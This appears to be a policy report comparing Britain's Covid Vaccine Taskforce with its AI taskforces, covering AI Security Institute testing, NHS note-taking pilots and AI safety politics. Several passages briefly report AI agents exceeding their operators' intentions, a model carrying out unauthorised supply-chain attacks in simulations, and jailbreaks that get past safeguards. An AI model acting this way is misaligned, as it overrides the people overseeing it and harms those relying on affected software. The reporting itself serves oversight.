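Hallett concluded that pharmacies were "underutilised" early in the vaccine rollout, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Use pharmacies earlier in future pandemics, says COVID-19 inquiry*. She thought they should start vaccinating sooner next time, especially where uptake is low or travel is difficult. NHS England initially required each pharmacy to give 1,000 doses a week. It allowed some to give 400 from February 2021, and that July it invited offers from those able to give 100.

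Lawson needed data before she could direct help to the right places. Vaccination sites did not ask about ethnicity until about the end of January 2021. In February her team gave local areas a tool that showed uptake by age, ethnicity and deprivation together, which helped them decide where to send mobile clinics or open new sites. NHS England admits that it is hard to tell which of these efforts worked, because so many were happening at once. Hallett has recommended better evaluation for future programmes.

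An AI programme could repeat this mistake if it counted only total use. A tool might work well for most patients but misunderstand people with strong accents, and this would barely change the average.

### From pilots to routine use

In 2021 the government moved Lawson to a new delivery unit at No. 10, hoping she would bring the vaccine rollout's approach to other public services, according to The Spectator's *No. 10 moves to kickstart the booster campaign* (2021). By that October she was returning to run the vaccination programme, which suggests ministers thought its success depended heavily on her.

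AI use has grown since then. In a National Audit Office survey published in 2024, 37% of government bodies had deployed AI, with 74 uses between them, according to UKAuthority's *Government needs a plan to achieve potential with AI*. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that by 2026 every department used it and 63% had a formal AI strategy, up from 35% a year earlier. But a department counts as using AI however few of its officials use it.

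A better measure would be how many pilots became part of normal work. The Government Digital Service didn't give that number when it reviewed the AI Exemplars in June 2026. It reported, though, that AI tools had summarised more than 150,000 meetings in the probation service, so at least one project got well past a small trial. But it found that expanding pilots was generally slow and took a lot of staff time and money. Teams had trouble proving the value of their projects early on, buying what they needed and getting their data ready. Several departments were also doing similar work without sharing it.

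The Public Accounts Committee (2025), the MPs who examine government spending, had reported on all these problems the year before: old technology, poor data, public trust, skills, procurement and the difficulty of expanding pilots. *Whitehall and AI* (Aiyar-Majeed and Gill, 2024), an article for the Institute for Government, described a system built in 1988 that managed records for about £104 billion of pension payments, and a main criminal records database that dated from 1974. AI tools can't use information that they can't get out of such systems. Replacing them is expensive and can go wrong, so ministers are tempted to put it off.

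Aiyar-Majeed and Gill also found that there was no consistent way to judge which pilots should expand, and that it was unclear who would decide. The AI Taskforce could fix both problems fairly easily by setting the same few measures for every pilot and naming the person who will decide whether it continues.

Building skills will take longer. In the 2024 survey, 70% of government bodies said a shortage of skills was holding them back, and in July 2026 the National Audit Office still considered it a significant risk. People who buy AI tools also need different training from those who use them, since procurement officers need to know what to ask a supplier and probation officers need to notice when a summary has left out a threat.

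A tool that saves time may not save money. The government has estimated that widespread use of AI could save £45 billion a year, but has not made that a target. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) is meant to help audit committees oversee AI projects as they expand. It warns public bodies not to assume that productivity gains will become savings across the organisation, according to Digital Watch's *UK NAO guide sets AI oversight questions for public bodies*.

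### A note-taking tool in a hospital

These problems arise with ambient voice technology, which listens to a conversation between a clinician and a patient, then drafts the clinical notes and any letters. The software freed up clinicians' time in a pilot in the emergency department at Leeds Teaching Hospitals, according to Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026). *AI Voice Scribes Enter NHS Wards at Scale* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a hospital trust in Leicester is giving it to thousands of clinicians after a pilot saved eight minutes per consultation.

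Earlier in the month that the AI Taskforce launched, the NHS announced a major rollout of AI tools as part of a £10 billion programme, according to Aldane's *NHS to use AI for faster care delivery*. Shroff (2026) reported on another large project, the rollout of Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, in *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians*. The 505,000 is not comparable with Lawson's totals, because she counted people who had received a vaccine, whereas a clinician with access to Copilot may never open it.

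Lawson's programme first had to decide who should be vaccinated first. The oldest people were most likely to die of Covid, so they had the most to gain from a vaccine. The hospital departments with the most to gain from note-taking software, however, may also be the riskiest places to start. Emergency doctors write notes under great pressure, but they work in noisy rooms, with frequent interruptions and patients they have never met. A hospital might sensibly begin with routine outpatient clinics, where clinicians have more time to check the software's drafts.

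The next step was to find sites that could handle the vaccine, which at first required special freezers. Note-taking software similarly requires a hospital patient record system that can accept its notes. If the software cannot put a note into the right record, a clinician has to copy it across by hand, which uses up some of the time saved. Lawson needed the freezers only for a matter of weeks, until the regulator allowed transport at fridge temperature, but replacing a hospital's record system can take years.

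Training for the vaccine was fairly simple to organise. National bodies wrote online modules, and people new to vaccinating also practised under supervision. Hospitals could share a basic course on note-taking software in the same way, but each department would need its own examples because different details matter in a children's clinic and a cancer clinic. Vaccinators generally get better with experience, but Aiyar-Majeed and Gill warn that busy people may come to trust AI tools more and more. For example, a doctor who has read 200 accurate AI drafts may not read the next one carefully.

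The benefits are harder to count than vaccinations. If the Leicester figure holds, a clinician with ten consultations in a day saves 80 minutes. The hospital can see more patients only if it changes the clinic's timetable. Otherwise staff may finish on time, which is useful but doesn't shorten the waiting list. The Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026), published on 2 December, recommends ways to turn the saved time into benefits for patients and staff.

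Safety is even harder to judge from a pilot. As an invented example, suppose one note in every thousand contains a dangerous mistake that the clinician misses. A pilot of 500 notes would have about a 60% chance of containing no such mistake. If 1,000 clinicians then each used the software for ten notes a day, there would be about ten such mistakes a day. Health Innovation West Midlands, the network's regional body, acknowledges in *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* that the effects on cost and safety "are still not well understood".

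Vaccines had the same problem with rare harms, and Lawson's team dealt with one quickly. On the first day of the programme, two people had severe allergic reactions, which staff reported through the Yellow Card scheme for collecting reports of side effects. At 11.30 that night, Lawson joined a call with the regulator and the government's senior medical advisers. They decided to continue but keep every patient under observation for 15 minutes. At 7.30 the next morning, her team told all the vaccinators to change their layout and staffing. To react as quickly to a fault in note-taking software, the NHS would need one place for staff to report it, someone who sees every hospital's reports, and a supplier that has to respond the same day.

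Legal responsibility is less settled for AI than it was for vaccines. The government agreed in advance to cover many claims against the vaccine companies, and people injured by a vaccine could apply for a state payment, although Hallett found that scheme inadequate. A patient harmed by a wrong note would normally have to prove negligence. The clinician who approved the note is professionally responsible for it, and the hospital usually has to pay for its staff's negligence. The contract determines whether the hospital can recover any of that money from the supplier, so hospitals need to agree this before they sign.

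The rollout suggests doing shared work, such as negotiating, once instead of separately at each hospital. In October 2026 the Health Innovation Network began to help with this by launching a programme to support hospitals that want the technology (Jary, 2026, *New programme to support meaningful adoption of ambient voice technology*). The network offers guidance on buying, introducing and evaluating the software, and brings hospitals together to compare experiences.

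*Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England's Midlands region has gone further and chosen Heidi Healthcare as its only supplier. This should simplify training and technical support, but hospitals there will find it harder to tell whether a rival's software makes fewer mistakes.

Vaccines and AI software differ most clearly after launch. Every patient who received the Pfizer vaccine got the same product, and most needed only two doses at first. A clinician decides at every consultation whether to use the software, and can quietly stop if it is annoying. Staff also had a strong reason to help with vaccinations. One volunteer quoted in *The Covid-19 vaccination programme* (Timmins and Baird, 2022) said it was "easily one of the best things I have ever done". Few people will feel that way about software for writing letters, so it has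 to make their own work easier.

A supplier can also replace the AI model underlying its software, and the new version may write better letters but leave out details that the old one kept. The pilot results then describe a product that the hospital no longer uses. A buyer such as the Midlands region could require notice of each change and keep a set of recorded practice consultations, with notes that clinicians have checked. It could test every new version on these recordings and refuse any that made more serious mistakes than the previous one.

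## The first AI taskforce built on this model, 2023

AISI, a government team, already tests new AI models, though for dangers rather than for mistakes in hospital notes. It grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023, also modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. One of the 2023 taskforce's first jobs was to bring AI into public services.

### From public services to safety

On 24 April 2023 Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on a huge amount of data so that it can do many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* set out the plan for the taskforce, which would build up British capability in these models, encourage public services and businesses to use them,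 and work on making them safe and reliable. It would spend the money on "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", and the first pilots in public services were due within six months.

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, helped design the taskforce, according to Time. He was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies when governments had no established way of dealing with those companies.

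In June the government chose Hogarth to chair the taskforce and report to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. He had founded a start-up and a venture capital fund, and had co-written an annual report on progress in AI since 2018. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

By then the priorities were shifting toward safety. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government said that safety research would be a key focus for the coming months. Sunak was also planning the first global summit on AI safety, which took place at Bletchley Park that November.

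On 7 September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government told MPs that the new name reflected the unit's role in evaluating the risks of the most advanced systems, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). The same statement still listed public-sector uses of AI among the taskforce's jobs.

Two months later the government divided those jobs, as DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) explains. It turned the taskforce into a permanent institute, still chaired by Hogarth, and gave it the safety research and testing. DSIT's policy officials kept the work of finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability. In April the £100 million had been for infrastructure and procurement, but in November DSIT cited it as proof that the UK was spending more on AI safety than any other country.

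The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Adam Beaumont came from the intelligence agency GCHQ later that year to run it, and wrote in a review of the year that the new name reflected a more focused remit. According to Transformer, his appointment confirmed that the institute was concentrating on national security.

### Hiring researchers

When Hogarth started work, DSIT employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth therefore made recruitment his first task and measured it by his team's combined years of frontier AI experience. After 11 weeks, the total was more than 50 years, according to the taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The table tracks the team after that, using the body's own reports and DSIT's last annual report.

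| Date | Name at the time | Research team |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce | 1 researcher in DSIT, with 3 years' experience |
| September 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | More than 50 years' experience in total |
| October 2023 | Frontier AI Taskforce | 150 years |
| February 2024 | AI Safety Institute | 23 technical researchers; 168 years |
| May 2024 | AI Safety Institute | More than 30 technical researchers |
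| March 2026 | AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff |

The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) wrote in its second progress report that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission", Hogarth wrote. Jade Leung took a large pay cut when she left OpenAI for the taskforce that October, according to Time's *Jade Leung*. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, later joined as research directors.

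It made sense to count years of experience while the government had almost no experts. But the total only reflects who has joined. One researcher with ten years' experience adds as much to it as ten researchers with a year each, and Parliament can't use it to judge whether the team's tests are any good. Bingham's goals for the Vaccine Taskforce described what the country should have by the end of the year, and it is much easier to hold a unit to account for goals like these.

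Some recruits did not stay long. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that David Krueger was returning to academia after six months and that Rumman Chowdhury, whose recruitment he had announced only in October, would work with the institute in some other way. Short stays did little harm to the Vaccine Taskforce, which lasted about two years, but a permanent body has to keep finding replacements.

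AISI also has to hire quickly. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI approached the Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, in 2024. AI specialists usually expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission let AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition, as long as the jobs and interviews met set conditions. It then checked how AISI had used this freedom and allowed more such appointments. These appointments are temporary. For example, AISI's head of testing got a 24-month term in April 2025, according to the Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025).

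The Commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations. Keenan had objected that taskforces' exemptions leave the normal system unchanged, but this exemption did spread. It required a regulator willing to try it, and it came a year after the government had promised Hogarth's unit special agility.

### What the institute produced

At the Bletchley summit, nine AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. The institute had begun pre-release testing by February 2024 and had evaluated 16 models by that November, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. Its researchers use automated tests that put hundreds of questions to a model to gauge quickly what it can do. Experts in a particular threat then try to get dangerous help from it. In other studies, ordinary users such as computer science students work with the model, and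 researchers measure whether it makes them better at a potentially harmful task.

The total had passed 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). That year, work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks uncovered dozens of weaknesses in their models' safeguards, including "universal jailbreaks", which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Since May 2024, the institute has also given away Inspect, its software for running such tests. Its *Fourth progress report* (AI Security Institute, 2024) announced the release. Other governments and some leading AI developers now use the software.

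Most of this comes from the institute's own accounts. The number of models tested also measures activity rather than results. Finding a weakness that a company then fixes is closer to a result, but nobody can estimate how many attacks that prevented, even as roughly as researchers have estimated how many lives vaccines saved. The institute doesn't certify models as safe and has no say over their release.

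Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026), and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute cannot legally require a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI did not regain access for 17 days. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, but two years later it still relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

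The Vaccine Taskforce had more to bargain with than AISI does. Companies wanted to sell to it, and it could offer them advance payments, help with trials and protection from legal claims. AISI can offer AI companies expert testing and access to government knowledge of national security threats, which are useful, but companies can refuse them.

### How much it copied from the Vaccine Taskforce

In June 2023 the government promised that Hogarth's unit would have the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority". According to a note at the end of his first progress report, published less than three months later, the unit "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's top official was the accounting officer, and the Treasury controlled the unit's spending as it did the rest of the department's.

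Bingham's unit faced Treasury controls too, but it had a higher spending limit and its own ministerial panel. Hogarth's published reports mention neither. His initial £100 million was under 2% of the £5.2 billion the Vaccine Taskforce requested in June 2020. DSIT promised to repeat the AI taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money.

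Hogarth copied the Vaccine Taskforce's staffing and structure: a chair from industry with a line to the Prime Minister, a senior civil servant to run the official side, and a home in a department that could pay the staff. He did not buy a portfolio of rival products, as Bingham had. Ilott moved from No. 10 to fill the civil service role. Nate Burnikell, the AI taskforce's head of safety, had worked in the joint No. 10 and Cabinet Office Covid-19 Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. Ilott had also worked there, so at least two of the officials who built the AI taskforce came from a different Covid taskforce than the one it was modelled on.

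The Institute for Government's *Kate Bingham’s crisis method needs modifying for 'peacetime' government* had warned against copying her venture capital approach in normal times, because governments rarely have unlimited money or a high appetite for risk. The think tank advised ministers to create urgency in other ways, such as recruiting scientific and digital experts and building coalitions across departments. Hogarth's experience mostly supports this advice. His unit made a lot of progress under ordinary spending rules, with good recruits and a fixed summit date.

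The recruits also helped to win more freedom later. Irving, who announced in 2026 that he was leaving AISI, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that friction with the rest of government had in many ways fallen during his time there. He thought success led to more success, because officials tend to give more freedom to people who have used it to get results. He was describing colleagues he liked, but the Civil Service Commission's account of its approvals is consistent with his.

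Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, want the 2026 taskforce to start with much more: a protected budget, fast approval from ministers, and power to direct departments that hold up progress. Hogarth managed without the power to direct departments, but he hardly needed it, because his researchers could test a model without asking a hospital or a job centre to change anything. AISI's success is therefore weak evidence that Vallance and Ilott can do without that power.

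### Henry de Zoete's explanation

Henry de Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI and led the work on the Bletchley summit and the creation of AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He had earlier worked closely with Dominic Cummings at the education department and on the Vote Leave campaign, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026). Cummings backed Vallance's plan for a vaccines taskforce in 2020. De Zoete returned to government in March 2026 as a part-time adviser, and by late August he was AISI's director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

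Before that appointment, he discussed his time in government with Hashemi in *How to make government work*. His main advice was that a minister or adviser has to manage a project personally, keep people to deadlines and clear obstacles, because otherwise nobody can be sure it will happen.

He also recommended a "forcing function", an event with a fixed date by which officials must have something to show. The Bletchley summit worked well because the Prime Minister was hosting it and foreign leaders were coming, so the team could not let the deadline slip. He thought ministers could do the same in less glamorous areas, using a speech, an event and a report instead of one summit, as long as they returned to the subject every week.

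This is a plausible account of 2023. Hogarth had less than five months between his appointment and the summit, and his team had to prepare demonstrations of AI risks for its first day. But de Zoete ran the summit, so he has reason to think it mattered. The AI companies also had their own reasons to cooperate, including a wish to influence any later regulation. And a deadline favours work that a team can finish in time to show visitors, such as a demonstration of a dangerous model, over work that takes longer, such as putting a working tool in every job centre.

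De Zoete also advised concentrating on things your own department controls and pays for. He said people in No. 10 constantly complain about how hard it is to get anything done, because all their work involves other departments. Safety testing met his condition, since Hogarth's researchers sat in DSIT and used its money. In 2026, the government gave a taskforce in the Prime Minister's own office the job of putting AI into public services, which did not meet the condition.

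### What happened to the public-service pilots

Hogarth's second progress report came out six days after the April deadline for the first pilots. Neither it nor his first report mentions a pilot in a public service. The first report comes closest when it explains that Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP, had joined the advisory board because she could speak about the use of AI in frontline work. Officials elsewhere in DSIT may have run pilots, but the taskforce did not report any as its own.

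Calling the whole taskforce a failure for this would be too harsh. The three original jobs needed different people, and Hogarth's recruits were researchers who could examine a model but had no particular experience of running a public service such as a benefits office. Dropping two of the jobs left his unit with a narrow task, somewhat like the one that had suited the Vaccine Taskforce. But the public-service work lost its well-known chair and much of the Prime Minister's attention as a result.

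That work continued in DSIT after the change of government. In July 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's first Technology Secretary, made improving public services the third aim of his plan for AI, according to the Institute for Government. DSIT then built several tools, including Redbox, an AI assistant for civil servants, and Consult, which sorts the replies to public consultations. In its final annual report, DSIT (2026) said these tools were in active use across departments. It also reported that 57% of its own staff saved at least an hour a week with AI tools, compared with 27% across the civil service. People who choose to work in a technology department are probably keener on such tools, but the gap suggests that it is much harder for a department to change habits in other departments than in its own.

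A team in No. 10 has been working on the same problem. Eoin Mulgrew, who leads its work across government, describes in *Rewiring the State* (2026) how the team brings in technical fellows, embeds engineers and builds tools that several services can reuse. He argues that institutions have to change before this can happen on a large scale.

The AI Taskforce took on the job that Hogarth's unit gave up, and it now shares a central office with AISI's technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise against having AISI lead the introduction of AI in public services, because the extra work could overstretch the experts it most depends on. A hospital choosing note-taking software, for example, also needs advice from someone who knows how its clinics run.

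## Goals, safety and the end of the job

A hospital knows that it wants accurate notes and less typing from note-taking software. The government has not said as clearly what the AI Taskforce as a whole should achieve, or when its work will be finished. Both questions were easier to answer for the Vaccine Taskforce.

### What counts as success

The Vaccine Taskforce needed a safe and effective vaccine, and people outside the unit decided whether it had one. In the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, about 43,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a dummy injection, without knowing which. By the final analysis, 162 volunteers given the dummy injection and eight given the vaccine had caught Covid with symptoms at least a week after their second dose. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine had prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162). The medicines regulator then judged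 whether the evidence on safety, effectiveness and manufacturing was good enough.

No trial can show whether the AI Taskforce has brought growth, prosperity or better public services. At the launch the Cabinet Office quoted Burnham as wanting "good growth in every postcode", but as of 6 December 2026 the government does not appear to have published numerical targets for the taskforce.

Growth would be a poor target anyway. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) cites international estimates of how much AI could add to annual UK labour productivity growth over the next decade, and they vary widely, from 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points. If the economy did grow faster, economists would struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of energy prices or trade. Even the part due to AI could not all be credited to the taskforce, because companies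 would have adopted a lot of AI without it.

Public services offer better targets. For example, the taskforce could promise that by the end of 2027 probation officers will spend half as much time writing up meetings, with no increase in serious errors, and ask the National Audit Office to check the result. This target specifies an outcome but leaves the choice of tool open, so the taskforce could switch if a better one appeared next month. Bingham's first goal similarly let her change how many vaccines she bought without changing whom they had to protect, or by when.

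Growth and better services can also conflict. In September 2026 the government opened £100 million of competitions for British AI start-ups to supply the public sector, according to *Government launches £100m AI scheme to back innovation and transform public services* (Benn, 2026). The scheme is meant to make the NHS more productive, strengthen defence and help the economy. Suppose a British tool saves a doctor six minutes per appointment and an American one saves eight. Buying the British tool may help a young company grow, but patients would be better off with the American one. The taskforce needs to decide in advance how many minutes it will give up to support British industry, or each buyer will make a different choice.

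### What Britain can offer AI companies

The UK gained some influence over vaccine makers in 2020 by being an early customer, and each contract entitled it to a fixed number of doses. Buying AI gives the government much less influence over AI companies. The NHS can give Microsoft's assistant to half a million staff without getting any say in how the models behind it are trained.

The £100 million scheme for start-ups is the closest AI equivalent to ordering a vaccine early. A start-up with no customers may badly need a first contract with the NHS, and the government can ask for something in return, such as access to test results. But firms based in the United States and China make most of the advanced models, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, and British courts and regulators have little power over those firms.

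This is less of a problem for everyday services. A council that wants to summarise letters can choose among many products. It can also use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, so a foreign supplier cannot switch it off. The Committee describes these models as cheap and easy to adopt, and Chinese companies are releasing more of them. But they are hard to control, because a company cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it.

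Britain is in a much weaker position to influence how companies develop their most powerful models. In *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) argue that the country still has things to offer. Earlier that year, AISI was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. Britain is also strong in AI for scientific research and has promising infrastructure companies, such as Fractile and OLIX, some backed by public money. Cavanaugh and Singer think ministers should value such companies for bargaining power as well as growth.

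They published this in July, two months before the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI. The dispute showed how much AISI's access depended on the American government's consent, however good its researchers were. The start-ups may eventually give Britain more to bargain with, but only if they make something that American or Chinese companies cannot easily get elsewhere.

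Parliament could make testing by AISI a condition of selling an advanced model in the UK. The Committee lists the lack of a legal power to demand access as one of ten gaps in the country's protection. Such a law would help, but a company could respond by delaying its British launch. The law would also be hard to apply to a model that an American company uses only internally, to help its researchers build the next one.

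Narayan told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that the UK had effectively banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that the country lacked the data centres and energy to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. A developer who copies material without a licence risks a civil claim from its owners, which is different from being forbidden to train a model. Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not cover a model trained in California and sold to a British hospital.

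### AISI in the Prime Minister's office

The medicines regulator could refuse a vaccine that Bingham's team had already bought. It was an agency of the health department, so it was not wholly separate from government, but it had its own scientists and independent advisers, and it had legal standards to apply.

The OPMC is responsible for both the taskforce that promotes AI and the institute that looks for its dangers. The two bodies also share people. Ilott used to run AISI, and Leung has a post in each body. The Cabinet Office said her earlier work for the Prime Minister had covered economic growth as well as national security.

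The best argument for this arrangement is that a Prime Minister is more likely to hear a warning that comes from his own office. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of advanced AI (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day and used it to justify a change of policy. If AISI had still been in a department, its warning would normally have gone through a secretary of state with other priorities.

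Its new home may not be the only reason for this, though. De Zoete was a Prime Minister's adviser before he ran AISI and knows how to get a letter read in No. 10. Burnham had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, some of whom were worried. Hogarth reported to Sunak in 2023 even though his unit was in DSIT.

Sharing an office could also help the taskforce choose better products. If AISI learns that a model is easy to trick into revealing private information, Ilott's team can keep the model out of job centres without waiting for a published report. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that people and businesses will not use AI unless they trust it, so good safety work should make the taskforce's job easier in the long run.

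The objection is that the people who want AI to spread could influence what AISI investigates and when it publishes. A minister could do this without suppressing anything, for example by asking AISI to delay a critical report until after a product launch or to spend the next month on something else. Burnham's letter shows how this could happen even with good intentions. The Prime Minister's Office said he had asked AISI to publish the letter that afternoon. Publishing it was the right decision, but Burnham apparently made that decision, and another Prime Minister might have kept the letter private.

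So far the AI Security Institute (AISI) has continued to publish unwelcome findings. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than the company's earlier models. It has also published an account of an AI agent that did things it was not supposed to do during AISI's own testing. These reports embarrassed an American company and AISI itself. It would be harder for AISI to publish a report that embarrassed the AI Taskforce, for instance one that found a serious fault in a tool Narayan had just announced.

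While DSIT still existed, the campaign group ControlAI proposed making AISI an independent regulator under that department, with power to enforce safety standards. This would make AISI harder to ignore, but it might lose some of the cooperation it has now. Engineers who show a researcher a weakness in the hope of getting help may be more careful about showing it to an inspector who can fine them. Parliament could avoid that by leaving AISI to test models and giving another body the power to stop a release.

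MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want the government, answering to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. That is reasonable, since scientists have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. But ministers can make that decision without controlling the evidence. A simple safeguard would be to let AISI's directors publish test results on their own authority, with exceptions only for national security and confidential company information. Ministers would have to explain in public when they use an exception.

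Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to help British companies that test and check AI, an industry that already employs about 12,500 people. AISI would help set the requirements for the most sensitive work, and the national accreditation body would certify the companies that met them. Keeping certification separate is sensible, because AISI would otherwise be judging firms it had been told to help.

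### From growth to guardrails

The July launch announcement contained almost nothing about AI's dangers apart from the line announcing AISI's move. Narayan said at the time that the taskforce would focus on growth, public services and opportunities across the country. A series of incidents over the next four months changed what ministers talked about.

On 7 September, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several cases in which AI agents, left to work on a task for hours or days, had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all reported such incidents. He also cited AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, more than a fivefold increase in a year. The newest models had improved even faster.

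At the party conference, Narayan was still reluctant to legislate, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But on 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) called public safety his "non-negotiable priority" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The statements do not strictly contradict each other, since he could still decide that no law was necessary, but his emphasis had shifted towards legislating.

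In the October speech, Narayan compared AI with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, with just four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he presented AISI as one of them.

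The comparison exposes a weakness in his position. Britain had factory laws before it had inspectors to enforce them. The inspectors introduced in 1833 had a legal right to enter a mill and could make rules that its owner had to obey. AISI has no such powers, and in 2026 it had no law to enforce.

Burnham went further at the Liaison Committee on 30 November, in an exchange published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. Burnham read out AISI's view that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

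AISI's statements were more cautious than the headlines. Its directors said they were "highly uncertain" and did not know whether AI could improve itself without people. The cyberattack figure is a count of reports, so it may have risen partly because victims had started looking for signs of AI. A recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had made the subject urgent, but the investigation was not finished. Burnham's office said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had helped. The possible harm is still serious enough that Burnham was right to raise it before the evidence was complete.

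He proposed four guardrails and said Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek an agreement on them, called the Manchester Compact. The table lists his proposals alongside what was still missing. The gap in the first row is based on a warning from AISI, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and the others are from the Committee's report.

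| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | What was missing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in | Reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems |
| Transparency | Developers say what they know about risks and report incidents quickly | A legal duty to report incidents |
| Independent checks | Outside experts examine how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories | A legal right of access to models |
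| AI for good | Developers keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them | Adequate safeguards for models that nobody can withdraw after release |

Parliament could pass a law within a year or two requiring companies to report incidents or give inspectors access, but it cannot secure reliable control of much more powerful systems by law, because researchers do not yet know how to guarantee it. For the first guardrail to have any effect, the government would therefore have to say what a company should do when it cannot prove that it has control. The obvious answer is to stop, but the Committee found that the UK has no power to make a company do so.

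A G20 agreement suits the problem better than a British law alone, because the G20 includes both the United States and China. Burnham will host the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), which gives the government a deadline of the kind de Zoete recommends. A year is a short time to negotiate a treaty, but if the most capable models keep improving at the rate AISI measured for cyber tasks, they will be able to handle tasks about five times as long by the time the leaders meet.

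The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promised on 30 November, mostly deals with organisations that might be attacked. It would toughen the rules for services such as energy, water and health, and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not require AI companies to show their models to anyone. It might not cover government services either, since ministers have committed only to reviewing whether it should.

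Sunak's 2023 taskforce also turned from public services to safety. This time different bodies handle the two, so Ilott's staff can keep working on job centres while AISI prepares for Manchester. But both need Burnham's attention, and the Prime Minister's Office did not mention the AI Taskforce in its announcement of 30 November. By 2 December Narayan, the minister who leads the taskforce, was advising people to open a second bank account in case of a cyberattack. If such work takes up his week, he will have less time to find out why a hospital's pilot has stalled.

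### How the Vaccine Taskforce closed

The Vaccine Taskforce ended in autumn 2022. By then several vaccines were in routine use and most of the remaining work was buying boosters. The UK Health Security Agency took over the supply of Covid vaccines, and the Office for Life Sciences, a government unit that works with the drug industry, took over much of the work on manufacturing and investment.

Catalent, an American manufacturer, bought the government's vaccine centre in Oxfordshire in April 2022 and later put the project on hold. The Essex centre turned to cell and gene therapies, which was useful but not its original purpose. In December 2022 the government signed a ten-year partnership with Moderna, which agreed to build a factory in Oxfordshire that could make up to 250 million vaccine doses a year in a pandemic.

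The Moderna factory can make vaccines for the NHS in ordinary years, so its staff stay in practice, which is a big advantage over a plant used only in emergencies. But it relies on one company and one type of vaccine, and nobody knows which type will work against the next virus. Other investment has been hard to keep. In January 2025 AstraZeneca dropped a £450 million plan to expand vaccine manufacturing near Liverpool after long talks over state support.

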